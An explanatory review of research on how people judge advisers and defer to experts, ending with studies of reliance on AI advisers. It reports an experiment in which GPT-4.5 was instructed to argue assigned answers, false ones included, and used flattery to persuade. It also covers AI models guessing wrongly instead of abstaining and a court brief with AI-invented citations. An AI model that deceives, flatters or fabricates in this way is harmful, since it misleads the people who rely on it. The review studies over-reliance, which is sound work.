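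The penalty for being wrong may also depend on why people believed the adviser. Vullioud and colleagues (2017) argue in *Confidence as an expression of commitment* that a speaker who sounds sure accepts a loss of reputation if the claim turns out to be false. In their experiments, speakers lost more trust when listeners had accepted a false message because of the speaker's confidence than when they had accepted it for some other reason. This would give speakers a reason not to bluff if they expect to meet the same listeners again, but it gives listeners little protection against a speaker who expects to be gone before anyone discovers the error.

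An adviser's mistakes may have lasting effects once they are discovered. Yaniv and Kleinberger found that people form opinions of advisers quickly and revise them unevenly, so a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain.

### Judging an adviser without feedback

People often have to judge advisers without ever learning who was right. One thing they can do is notice how often an adviser agrees with them. If a judge is right with probability *a*, an adviser is right with probability *b*, there are two possible answers and their errors are unrelated, they will agree with probability

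*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*).

The first part is the chance that both are right and the second is the chance that both are wrong. The table applies the formula to two advisers, one right 80% of the time and the other 60%.

| How often the judge is right | Agreement with the better adviser | Agreement with the worse adviser |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 74% | 58% |
| 70% | 62% | 54% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 44% | 48% |

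A judge who is right 70% of the time will agree with the better adviser more often, but the advisers will differ much less in agreement than in accuracy. A judge who is guessing learns nothing from agreement, and one who is usually wrong will prefer the worse adviser.

Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, proposed that people improve on simply counting how often an adviser agrees with them by giving more weight to the cases in which they feel sure. If a judge is right 90% of the time when sure, the two advisers' rates of agreement with the judge in those cases differ by 16 percentage points, twice the difference for a judge who is right 70% of the time. The extra weight helps only if the judge's confidence is well calibrated.

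In the first experiment, 46 people made hundreds of quick judgements about which of two boxes contained more dots. The task adjusted its difficulty so that they were right about 71% of the time. Four virtual advisers took turns giving a second opinion. Two were right 80% of the time and two were right 60% of the time, and only one adviser in each pair was well calibrated. Half the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the other half had no feedback on individual answers.

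Even without that feedback, the accurate and the well-calibrated advisers had more influence. People can therefore learn something about an adviser's quality from their own judgements alone. The no-feedback group also gave these advisers somewhat higher explicit ratings, but with only 23 people the differences could have been due to chance.

In the second experiment, advisers' errors were no longer unrelated to the participant's. One adviser was right only 60% of the time but agreed with about five in six of the participant's wrong answers. Another was right 80% of the time but agreed with only one in six. Without feedback, people rated advisers who often agreed with them as competent, whether or not they were accurate. Accuracy had a small effect on how much advisers influenced them, but agreement mattered more. With feedback, accuracy counted for much more in the ratings, although people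 still favoured advisers who agreed with them.

In the third experiment, every adviser had the same overall accuracy and the same overall rate of agreement with the participant. One adviser agreed more often when the participant was sure and right, and another when the participant was unsure and right. With feedback, people rated the second adviser as more competent than the first. Without feedback, they rated the first adviser highest, but not reliably higher than the second. Preferring the first adviser is unhelpful because an adviser who supports a person's firm opinions adds little to what that person already knows.

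Shared mistakes are common outside the laboratory, since friends and colleagues often read the same news and learned from the same teachers. An adviser who repeats a person's error will seem to confirm it, as happened when students in Tullis and Goldstone's classes grew more confident after agreeing on a wrong answer. Agreement is a real check on an adviser only if the person reached the first answer independently and had some chance of being right. People who discussed questions with AI assistants didn't learn to favour the accurate ones without feedback, as Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*

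### Impressive lecturers

A student who listens to a lecture on an unfamiliar subject often has no answer of their own to compare with the teacher's. In the best-known study of this situation, *The Doctor Fox Lecture* (1973), Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly hired an actor to lecture on mathematical game theory and the education of physicians, a subject he knew nothing about. They introduced him as Dr Myron L. Fox, an authority on applying mathematics to human behaviour, and coached him to fill a charming talk with contradictions, invented words and irrelevant remarks.

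Fifty-five people, mostly psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers and educators, saw the lecture live or on film. None detected the hoax, and their answers to a questionnaire were mostly favourable. Many said the talk had stimulated their thinking.

The experiment by Naftulin and colleagues is good evidence that an empty talk can earn high ratings, but weak evidence that the audience accepted the speaker's claims. The talk made few coherent claims, and the questionnaire did not ask people whether they had learned anything. Naftulin and colleagues still argued that a speaker's style could seduce an audience into feeling that it had learned something. Peer and Babad (2014), in *The Doctor Fox Research (1973) Rerevisited*, showed the original film to new groups of students and also asked whether they had learned anything. The students again rated the lecture well but did not think they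 had learned from it.

Later experiments used real lessons and tested what students remembered. Carpenter, Wilford and colleagues (2013), in *Appearances can be deceiving*, showed students a short video explaining why calico cats are nearly always female. In one version, the instructor stood upright, looked at the camera and spoke fluently. In the other, she hunched over her notes and read haltingly from them. Students who saw the fluent version expected to remember more, but they did not.

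Toftness, Carpenter and colleagues (2018) used a longer lecture of about 22 minutes in *Instructor fluency leads to higher confidence in learning, but not better learning*. Students rated the fluent instructor higher, but their test scores did not consistently differ. Overall, they also did not predict higher scores for themselves, so a polished delivery does not always make students overestimate their learning.

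These experiments also don't show whether fluency makes people more willing to accept falsehoods, because both groups in each experiment heard the same accurate script. To test this, a researcher would need to plant errors in the lecture and see whether students accepted more of them from the fluent instructor, preferably with something at stake.

People can express caution about an adviser and still follow the advice, which is a further reason not to treat ratings as a measure of belief. The correlation between an adviser's credibility rating and how far people moved after the advice was 0.44 in Sah and colleagues' first experiment and only 0.20 in the second. People who had seen the results rated a confident, accurate adviser 4.41, and people who had not rated the adviser 3.54, but both groups moved nearly the whole way to the advice.

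Influence is a closer measure of belief than ratings are, but Raees and Papangelis (2026) argue in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of research on AI advice, that neither shows whether people distinguish correct advice from incorrect advice. An audience could give two lecturers the same rating while accepting every error from one and none from the other.

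## When is it reasonable to defer to someone who may be wrong?

It is reasonable to defer to someone who is more likely to be right, even though this means accepting some errors. Suppose a pupil would get 60 of 100 yes-or-no questions right on her own, and her teacher would get 90. If the pupil always follows the teacher, she accepts all ten of the teacher's errors, so her over-reliance is as high as it can be, but she gets 90 answers right instead of 60.

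Disagreeing with the teacher is not enough reason for the pupil to keep her own answer. If their errors are unrelated, they will disagree on about 42 of the 100 questions, and the teacher will be right on 36 of those. The pupil should keep her own answer only when her evidence on a particular question makes it more likely to be right than the teacher's, which here means more than 90% likely.

Thinking for herself helps the pupil only if she is good at judging when she knows the answer. Suppose she knows 20 of the answers and guesses the other 80, which gives her about 60 right. If she can tell which 20 she knows, she can keep those answers, follow the teacher on the rest and expect to get 20 + 72 = 92 right. But if she feels sure of 40 answers and only 30 of them are right, keeping all 40 and following the teacher on the other 60 gives her an expected 30 + 54 = 84 right, which is worse than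 the 90 she could expect by following the teacher every time.

The teacher's 90% is an average too, and it may not apply to a particular question. A four-year-old who has just watched an adult hide a toy has better evidence of where it is than the adult's general reliability, and is right to ignore the adult's false statement about its location.

### Three accounts of trust

The pupil in this example knows how often her teacher is right, but most listeners don't know this about the people they listen to. Philosophers and psychologists have offered three main accounts of why people believe what others tell them and whether they should.

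On the first account, belief is the default. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid held that people are naturally disposed to tell the truth and to believe what they hear. Tyler Burge defends a modern version, in which people are entitled to accept what they are told unless they have stronger reasons not to. The main argument for this view is that nobody has personally checked enough testimony to establish that it is generally reliable, so a child who demanded proof first could never start learning. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, doubts this argument because adults' first conversations with a child are mostly about things they can both see, such as a cat or a toy under the piano. The child may therefore have good evidence that speakers usually know what they are talking about.

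The psychologist Daniel Gilbert went further than Reid, proposing that people cannot understand a statement without at first believing it. Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, tested this by interrupting people as they learned whether statements were true. In one experiment, people read supposed translations of Hopi words, such as "A monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. If something distracted them during the signal, they tended to remember false statements as true.

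Later work suggests a weaker conclusion. Vorms, Harris and Hahn (2019), in *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions*, repeated the Hopi experiment with statements about the real world. People mistook false statements for true ones more often than the reverse when the statements were plausible, but mistook true ones for false more often when they were implausible. *Descartes versus Spinoza* (2015) reports that people leaned towards "true" when they had to answer true or false, but not when they could say they were undecided. More recently, *Processing of veracity cues* again found that people more often remember false information as true than the reverse. So people seem to lean towards belief, but this depends on what they hear and how researchers question them.

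The idea that listeners believe what they are told by default best explains the three-year-olds who kept looking for a sticker wherever the adult said it was, and the preschoolers who accepted new words from a lone speaker with a record of errors. It explains less well the children who correct an adult for misnaming an object. Defenders of the idea can say that these children had a reason to override the default, but they then have to explain how a listener notices such reasons.

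The second account starts from this point. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue that people could not recognise a reason for doubt unless they were already watching for one. They compare listeners to pedestrians on a crowded street, who walk among strangers without fear but watch where everyone is going. Their main argument is evolutionary. Speakers often gain by influencing others, whether or not what they say is true, while listeners gain only from the truth. If listeners believed everything, speakers would exploit them until listening was no longer worthwhile. People still rely heavily on communication, so they must be able to filter out enough falsehoods to keep listening worthwhile. In *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, Sperber (2013) adds that this watchfulness does much to keep speakers honest.

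Much of this vigilance may take little effort. To understand a remark, a listener has to recall related beliefs, and this can expose a contradiction. If Lucy says that Gil is 22, a listener who thought he was a doctor will probably notice the conflict and doubt either Lucy or their own belief about Gil. Sperber and Hugo Mercier argue that reasoning evolved largely to help people persuade wary listeners and judge the arguments they hear.

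Vigilance best explains why children prefer accurate, well-informed speakers, and why some students moved towards right answers even when their partners were no more confident than they were. In *The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children's vigilance towards deception*, Mascaro and Sperber (2009) also found that three-year-olds prefer a kind speaker's testimony to a malicious speaker's.

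The account has the most trouble explaining the three-year-olds who took advice from someone they had just seen trick another person. They may have done so partly because children do not show that they understand a liar's statement to be false until about age four, as Mascaro and Sperber found. Three-year-olds may also have little need for vigilance, since most of what they hear comes from people who want them to do well. But that is a reason to think young children are mostly trusting, as the first account says.

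The third account, often called the assurance view, treats trust as a relationship between people as well as an inference from evidence. A man who shows a friend a seashell gives her evidence that he has one, but if he only tells her about it, he gives her his word and takes responsibility for its truth. This would explain why he might be hurt if she insisted on checking his pocket. A purely evidential account has difficulty explaining this, because checking a piece of evidence, such as a thermometer reading, wrongs no one.

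Pesch and Koenig (2018), in *Varieties of trust in preschoolers' learning and practical decisions*, tested whether trusting someone to keep a promise is separate from believing her claims. An experimenter told children aged three and four that they could use some worn crayons or wait for better art supplies. She kept her word with some children and came back empty-handed to others. In a third group, she said she wanted the best supplies for herself but then brought the child another set. She then left each child alone with a marshmallow and promised a second one to those who waited. Children with whom she had kept her word waited about 12 minutes on average, compared with 9 and 7 minutes in the other two groups. They also favoured her more often when sharing coins between her and a stranger. But when she and the stranger disagreed about where an object was, her earlier behaviour made no reliable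 difference to whom the children believed.

Pesch and Koenig conclude that children can lose trust in a person without losing trust in what that person says. But a child who has waited twice for nothing has ordinary evidence that waiting is pointless. The result for the hidden objects is also hard to interpret, because children sided with the experimenter only about half the time even when she had kept her word. She had also brought every child a second marshmallow before those questions, which may have repaired her reputation.

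The assurance view explains well why a spoken falsehood fooled three-year-olds for longer than a misplaced arrow did, since only the speaker had given her word. It explains less well why children trusted voice assistants and robots according to their past accuracy. It also doesn't solve the pupil's problem, because she still needs some reason to think that her teacher is careful about giving her word. The teacher's word gives the pupil someone to hold responsible for a wrong answer, but it makes the answer more likely to be true only if the teacher takes that care.

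### Why even experts have to defer

Educated people depend on others in this way too. The main example in Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) is a physics paper with 99 authors. The researchers spent about 50 person-years building and improving equipment and about 50 more collecting data, and one group spent about 60 analysing a third of the results. Nobody could have done all this alone, and many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a particular number. Even expert physicists therefore have to rely on others, as laypeople do, for much of their own research.

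Hardwig says a layperson can have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons for a claim. He denies that this gives the layperson evidence for the claim itself, because learning that an expert has made the claim doesn't strengthen the case for it. Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, rejects this but agrees that experts depend on each other. The example of the pupil supports Almassi. The teacher's answer adds nothing to what the teacher already knew, but it is evidence for the pupil because it should change what the pupil thinks is likely.

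Hardwig concludes that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. A patient may object to a diagnosis, but only someone with the doctor's training can judge whether the objection is good. Hardwig makes an exception when the layperson has reason to think that the expert is biased, lying or protecting colleagues. He also accepts that a layperson who defers for good reasons will sometimes believe something false.

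Deferring to a doctor is reasonable for a patient whose own diagnosis would rarely be better than the doctor's. But patients also know things that their doctors do not, such as whether they took the last prescription, and deferring on those matters would be a mistake.

### Choosing between two experts

When the best experts disagree, Hardwig can suggest little more to a layperson than suspending judgement or choosing on some admittedly non-rational basis. Goldman is more hopeful. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* explains that he would have novices judge the experts instead of trying to settle the question directly. He lists five kinds of evidence a novice might use, though a confident but mistaken expert could do well on any of them.

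A novice can first look at the experts' arguments. A novice who can verify the premises and see that they support the conclusion doesn't need to trust the expert, but most of the premises will be too technical to verify. The novice can still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered, which suggests that the first knows more. Goldman warns against relying on how quickly and smoothly an expert replies, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can reply this way without knowing more. A mistaken expert can also win the exchange because the opponent is badly prepared.

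Agreement from other experts is reassuring only if they would have noticed an error. Credentials and the opinions of people who assess experts have a similar weakness, because they rest on what others in the field believe. They also concern general competence, and a doctor who deserves all of her qualifications can still be wrong about a particular patient.

Evidence of bias is often easier for a novice to find. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of the studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. But an expert with nothing to gain can be sincerely mistaken, and outsiders may not notice a bias that a whole field shares. Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance*, also asks what to do when every available expert may have a stake in the answer.

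Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. A novice can sometimes judge one without knowing the right answers in advance, because some answers become easy to check later. Only an astronomer can work out whether there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on a certain day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can see whether it happens. Similarly, someone who can't repair an air conditioner can tell whether it works afterwards. A run of successes is especially convincing when there were thousands of possible answers, because lucky guesses are then unlikely.

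Anyone who keeps track of how often an expert is right will eventually notice if that expert is confident but often wrong. But even an expert who is right 90% of the time may be wrong today. Track records are also often unavailable. Goldman notes, for example, that jurors cannot look up witnesses' track records.

An honest, well-qualified expert could therefore meet all five criteria and still be wrong. The criteria can help a novice find someone who is right more often, but the novice is unlikely to notice a good expert's occasional mistake without an argument they can follow.

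### When two advisers agree

Agreement between advisers can be strong evidence when their errors are unrelated, but it adds nothing when one copies the other. Suppose two advisers are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions. If their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of questions and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. They agree on 68% of questions, so when they agree they are right 64/68, or about 94%, of the time. If the second adviser copies the first, they always agree and are right only 80% of the time.

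Goldman shows that a second opinion adds support only if the second adviser is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong. The table applies this to three kinds of second adviser.

| Second adviser | Agrees when the first is right | Agrees when the first is wrong | Shared answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers independently | 80% | 20% | 94% |
| Copies on a random half of questions | 90% | 60% | 86% |
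| Always copies | 100% | 100% | 80% |

A second adviser who hears the first adviser's reasons, looks for flaws and then agrees still adds support, because they might have caught a mistake.

A smaller group can therefore be a better guide than a larger one. Suppose a guru and ten followers who copy her say yes, while two independent advisers say no. If everyone is right 80% of the time and the two answers were equally likely to begin with, the evidence favours "no" by 4 to 1, although eleven of the thirteen people said yes.

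In *When experts disagree*, Coady objects that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. Followers could add support, for instance, by choosing well whom to follow. If ten people picked their guru after studying her record, a novice who knows nothing about her learns something from their choice. In the example above, however, the novice already knows how often she is right, so the followers add nothing.

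Young children do not seem to notice whether advisers are relying on the same evidence. In *Investigating Sensitivity to Shared Information and Personal Experience*, Gelpí, Otsubo and colleagues (2025) showed four- and five-year-olds two jars, one with five red balls for every yellow one and the other with the reverse. An experimenter secretly chose one jar. In one version of the task, three adults each looked at a ball from that jar, which the child could not see, and said it came from the mostly red jar. The child then received a yellow ball from the same jar.

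If each adult saw a different ball and judged sensibly, the evidence favours the red jar by 25 to 1. If all three saw the same ball, their testimony provides only as much evidence as the child's own ball, and the odds are even. In both cases, children chose the jar that matched their own ball about three-quarters of the time. Those who did so when the adults had seen different balls should have deferred to the adults.

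Part of the reason may be that the children could see and hold their own ball, whereas the adults appeared on video and kept theirs hidden. Children did much better on a similar task that showed them the evidence without any testimony, so they probably struggled to work out what the adults had seen. Adults who did the original task sided with the majority when its members had seen different balls, but had no preference when they had all seen the same one. In other experiments, where the shared source was less obvious, adults sometimes treated several people repeating one source as if each had found out independently.

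## How often do people accept an AI adviser's errors?

People are most likely to accept an AI adviser's error when they are unsure of their own answer. In one experiment, 23 of 24 students gave up a right answer they had little confidence in after an AI with a perfect record argued against it. Teams of expert quiz players who already had the right answer gave it up for an AI's wrong one less than 2% of the time. People become warier when they learn about an adviser's earlier mistakes, but they often have no way to learn about them.

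### Five conversations with an adviser

Jones and colleagues ran four experiments using 30 questions with two possible answers, mostly about physics, probability and logic. One question was when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half as big as it is on day 10. The answer is day 9, not day 5. Students in the first experiment got about half the questions right, no better than guessing. Each student then discussed five of the questions with an "advisor" by text message, for up to five minutes per question, and answered them again.

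The adviser was GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025. The researchers told it which answer to defend, asked it to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to make false claims. On the first four questions, it defended the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the condition. On the fifth, it always argued against the student's own answer, so the researchers could measure how much influence it had by then. Some students learned the right answer after each conversation and others never did. The researchers warned students in the instructions that the adviser might be wrong.

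The table shows how often people adopted the adviser's answer to the fifth question. The fourth experiment used adults recruited online instead of students, and GPT-5 instead of GPT-4.5.

| Experiment | The person's own answer | Feedback | Adviser always right so far | Right half the time | Always wrong so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | Unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
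| 3 | Sure, and right | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | Sure, and right | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 | Sure, and right half the time | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |

Without feedback, an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row was about as persuasive as one that had been right four times in a row. The gap between 38% and 48% in the third experiment could easily be due to chance. But even 38% is striking, because these students had been 95% sure of an answer that was right.

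Feedback made students much warier of the bad adviser, but also more likely to accept an error from the good one. In the third experiment, the adviser was always wrong on the fifth question. Among students whose adviser had been right on the first four questions, 67% of those who got feedback accepted the error, compared with 38% of those who got none.

Even with feedback, students in the first experiment often followed an adviser they had reason to distrust. Those whose adviser had always been wrong rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7 on average, yet 61% adopted its final answer. Some would probably have switched anyway, because their average confidence in their own answer was only about 21%, and Jones and colleagues estimate that people so unsure would switch about 40% of the time by chance. These students also thought it about equally likely that the adviser was making honest mistakes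 or following instructions to mislead them.

### Telling true claims from false ones

In the first experiment, students adopted the adviser's final answer 76% of the time when it was true and 82% of the time when it was false. This 6-point difference is not reliably different from zero. The conversations also did not make students more accurate. On the final question, 51% were right before talking to the adviser and 47% were right afterwards, while students' average confidence rose from 21% to 76%.

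People were better at telling true advice from false on questions they felt sure about. In the second experiment, the first conversation was always about such a question, and when the adviser disagreed with them, students adopted its answer 88% of the time if it was true and 54% of the time if it was false. Combining all four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that people were about one percentage point more likely to adopt a true claim than a false one when they were 50% confident in their own answer, and about 17 points more likely when they were 90% confident. However, 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong, so confidence was a poor guide to when to reject the adviser's answer.

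Oddly, students who resisted the adviser's early falsehoods did not trust it less later. Jones and colleagues suggest that these students were sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

The design also removed a clue people normally have. In Pescetelli and Yeung's experiments, people learned without feedback which advisers were accurate, partly by noticing who agreed with them. Jones and colleagues arranged for students to have been right about two of the first four questions, and for every adviser to agree with them on two, so agreement couldn't help students judge an adviser. Someone who asks an AI about a familiar subject may learn more about its accuracy from its answers, although people often turn to AI for what they don't know.

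The AI's arguments persuaded students more than its answer alone did. In the third experiment, 42% of students who had a conversation with the AI adopted its answer on the final question, compared with 17% of those who saw only a one-line hint giving the answer. True hints persuaded no better than false ones, so people seem to need some discussion to spot a falsehood. When the AI flattered the student in its first message, its odds of persuading them were about 2.5 times as high, but this is only a correlation because the researchers did not control when the AI used flattery.

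Human advisers were less persuasive than the AI, and people were somewhat better at resisting their errors. In the fourth experiment, GPT-5 advised some people and other participants advised the rest. On the final question, people adopted the AI's answer 78% of the time when it was true and 63% when it was false, compared with 65% and 33% for human advisers. The gap between true and false answers was therefore 15 points with the AI and 32 points with a human, though the difference between these gaps could be due to chance. Human advisers did worst when they had to defend a false answer that they themselves had rejected, persuading people only 26% of the time.

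These rates don't measure how often people accept a chatbot's errors in ordinary use. The adviser was trying to win arguments, whichever side it was on, and nobody earned anything for a right answer. The conversations also took place in a single session, so the experiments can't show what people learn about a chatbot over months.

### Giving up "I don't know"

A person who doubts both their own answer and the adviser's can decline to answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on whether people still do this when they can ask an AI. The 3,132 participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always leave a question blank or say they didn't know.

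The researchers chose questions that the AI, a model called Step 3.5 Flash, would nearly always get wrong. In three of the experiments, some people also earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and received nothing for declining to answer. The table shows how often people declined.

| Experiment | No AI | AI | No AI, money at stake | AI, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
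| 1a: people could ask the AI | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b: people could ask for a stored AI answer | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2: same, and people rated their confidence | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3: same as 1b, with reminders about the money | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4: the AI's answer appeared automatically | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

In the groups with no money at stake, people were right 27.5% of the time without AI and 9.2% of the time with it. The AI therefore led some people to give wrong answers to questions they would have got right without it. Yet the groups' average confidence, measured only in the second experiment, was 76 out of 100 with AI and 30 without.

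Having money at stake helped a little in the third experiment. People asked for the AI's answer to 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 when no money was at stake, and the share they got right rose from 11% to 16%. But they still did much worse than people without AI. They declined to answer 8% of the questions and got 76% wrong, which would lose them an average of 36 cents over six questions. By the same calculation, people without AI would lose about 3 cents.

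Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that people lower their standard for knowing enough to answer when a fluent answer is available. The confidence ratings point to a simpler explanation, that people kept much the same standard but became surer of their answers. With 10 cents to win or lose, answering pays on average if the chance of being right is above 50%, so it makes sense for someone who trusts the AI's answer that much to give it. On this account, people were wrong to believe the AI, but answering was sensible given that belief.

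Participants also had some reason to believe the AI. Some more capable models the researchers tried were often right about most of these films, and nobody told participants that their AI would do badly. The experiments therefore show how far people will accept an AI's answers on a subject where it does badly, but not whether people stop saying "I don't know" as readily when the AI is usually right, or whether that would do any harm.

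### Quiz teams who were seldom misled

People who know a subject well can do much better. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied 23 experienced trivia players who competed in teams, each with two AI teammates. In the collaborative part of the game, the players agreed on their own answer, then saw each AI's answer, stated confidence and explanation before giving a final answer. The players were right 42.8% of the time before seeing the AIs' answers and 81.7% afterwards. An AI picked at random was right 59.4% of the time.

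When the players' own answer was right, they gave it up for an AI's wrong answer only 1.7% of the time. They seldom had to resist both AIs at once, which may partly explain why this looks so different from the students' results. At least one AI was right on 77.6% of questions, and counting the players' own answers raises this to 81.2%. The players were therefore right while both AIs were wrong on only 3.6% of questions, or about 8% of those they answered correctly on their own. When the two AIs agreed on a wrong answer, they misled the players more than 10% of the time.

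The 1.7% also leaves out every error that players accepted when they did not start with the right answer. On about half of the questions, they had no answer or little confidence in the one they had. In these cases they took an AI's answer 96.3% of the time, and the AI was right in 73.4% of them. These figures suggest that players accepted a wrong AI answer on roughly 13% of all questions because they had nothing better. Taking the AI's answer was usually sensible, since a right answer earned points and they had little to lose by guessing. But when they were unsure, the experts deferred about as readily as the students.

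An AI could also do harm by agreeing with a mistake. Players failed to adopt an available right answer 64.5% of the time when one AI backed their wrong answer. This resembles the experiments in which people gave too much credit to human advisers who agreed with them.

### Expertise, feedback and stakes

Expertise probably helped the quiz players mainly by giving them correct answers they had reason to be sure of. Feeling generally expert in a subject seems to help less. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who rated themselves as more expert in a subject were somewhat more accurate, but no better at resisting the adviser. People who enjoy effortful thinking resisted it more. Among the quiz teams, the strongest players were not the best at using AI. One strong team ignored too much good advice, and one weak team accepted too much bad advice.

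The players could also see which AIs answered correctly during a match and choose their teammates for the next round accordingly. In one match, an AI was given the start of a question about a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat and answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the team immediately stopped that AI from answering on its own for the rest of the game. When the two AIs disagreed, the rate at which teams picked the right one rose from 27% to 75% over the tournament.

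People can notice an adviser's errors from their own knowledge, without being told the correct answers. The three- and four-year-olds who stopped trusting inaccurate voice assistants and robots could notice the errors only if they already knew some of the answers. Experience with a machine does not by itself provide this feedback. Children familiar with smart speakers were more willing than others to accept impossible answers from them, and may have heard many useful answers without ever catching a mistake.

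Of these three factors, Marcoccia and colleagues varied only the stakes, and a few cents made a modest difference. People may not check even when the stakes are much higher. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) cites a case in which lawyers submitted a court brief with six citations to cases that an AI had made up. The lawyers had expertise, a reputation to lose and an easy way to look the cases up.

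The two studies can't show how much each factor contributed to the gap between the students and the quiz players, because they also differed in other ways. The students faced one AI that was instructed to win an argument. The players worked in groups, and they could compare two AIs and read explanations from systems that were meant to answer correctly. Having a second AI may have mattered a great deal, just as preschoolers are better at avoiding an unreliable speaker when someone else offers a different answer.

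### When the AI admits that it doesn't know

People would have fewer errors to resist if AI systems declined to answer when they were likely to be wrong. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge, measures how often they guess instead. Among the questions a model failed to answer correctly, it calculates the share that received a wrong answer rather than a partial answer or none.

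This guessing rate varies widely between models. In September 2026, it was 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 92% for its GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). In October, the firm introduced a version of the test that leaves out some easier questions. The lowest rate on that version is 4%, for two of Google's Gemini 4 models.

A model with a high guessing rate can still be right most of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly, more than any other model. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, is 67, so it answers about 12% of the questions incorrectly. That is more than half of the 21% it doesn't get right, but a user who believed every answer it gave would be misled only about 13% of the time (12 out of 91).

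A model that guesses less can be safer to believe but less useful. Suppose a model answers 50% of questions correctly and guesses wrong on 4% of the rest. It would be wrong on 2% of all questions, so only about 4% of its answers would be wrong, but it would leave 48% of the questions without a full answer.

Whether a cautious model helps also depends on how people respond when it gives no advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave 455 people eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Each person chose an option, saw the AI's advice and could then change their choice. For some people, the AI advised on every decision. For others, it showed only "No advice available" on two of the middle four decisions. This second group had been told that the AI would advise when it judged its input useful.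 Everyone received advice on the last two decisions, and nobody learned whether they or the AI had been right.

People who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance accepted the final advice 53% of the time if the AI had sometimes stayed silent, compared with 38% if it had always advised. They had started out about equally receptive in both groups, but only those who received constant advice accepted less of it as the task went on. Among everyone else, silence seemed to lower acceptance slightly, from 73% to 68%, but this could be due to chance.

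Wolczynski and colleagues argue that silence saves confident users the effort of weighing another recommendation against their own opinion. These users did report less mental effort, but the researchers estimate that this raised acceptance by only 2.3 percentage points of the 15-point difference. The size of the effect is also uncertain because only 115 people counted as knowledgeable.

The AI's advice was always sound in this experiment, so greater acceptance was harmless. With a fallible AI, the benefit would depend on whether it withheld advice on the questions it would get wrong. Suppose an AI would be wrong on 20 of 100 questions and a user accepts 60% of its errors, or 12. If it skips 25 questions at random, about 15 errors remain, and a user whose acceptance rises to 80% still accepts 12. If the 25 skipped questions include 15 of the errors, only five remain and the user accepts four.

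An AI can also answer but express doubt. Wolczynski and colleagues cite 2024 research by Kim and others in which people looking up information relied less on an AI's wrong answers when it expressed uncertainty in the first person. As with human speakers, hedging helps people tell right answers from wrong ones only if the AI is well calibrated. If an AI is right on 80 of 100 questions and hedges every answer, a user might accept 70% of its answers, right or wrong, instead of 90%. The user would then accept 14 errors instead of 18, but only 56 right answers instead of 72.

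The AIs in the quiz tournament were not well calibrated against one another. When players relied on the AIs' stated confidence to choose an answer, they were right only 52% of the time. The AIs' explanations were sometimes a better guide. On one question, one AI agreed with the players with 95% confidence, and the other gave a different answer with 80% confidence. The players read both explanations, preferred the one that cited the question's wording, and switched to the less confident AI's answer, which was right.

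## Do judges helped by AI check its claims or trust it?

Judges helped by AI usually check some of its claims and trust others. They tend to accept its true claims more often than its false ones, but they still accept many false ones, and hearing the AI argue can make them more likely to believe whatever it says. They check best when the help includes something to check against, such as a quotation from the original document. In most of these experiments, though, the judges could understand the material but lacked time or documents.

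### Telling checking from trust

Researchers can tell checking from trust by comparing how often a judge accepts the same helper's true claims and its false ones. Changing how much the judge trusts the helper moves both rates in the same direction. Trust alone can't create a gap between them, because the same helper makes every claim. That gap, called the judge's discrimination, has to come from something that differs between the true claims and the false ones.

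Overall accuracy may not show whether judges check a helper's claims or simply trust them. Suppose a helper makes 100 yes-or-no claims and 80 are right. A judge who accepts them all scores 80%. A judge who accepts 90% of the true claims and 40% of the false ones scores 84%, by correctly accepting 72 and correctly rejecting 12. But if the helper is right more than about 86% of the time, the trusting judge scores higher.

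| How often the helper is right | Judge who accepts everything | Judge who checks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 80% | 80% | 84% |
| 95% | 95% | 88.5% |

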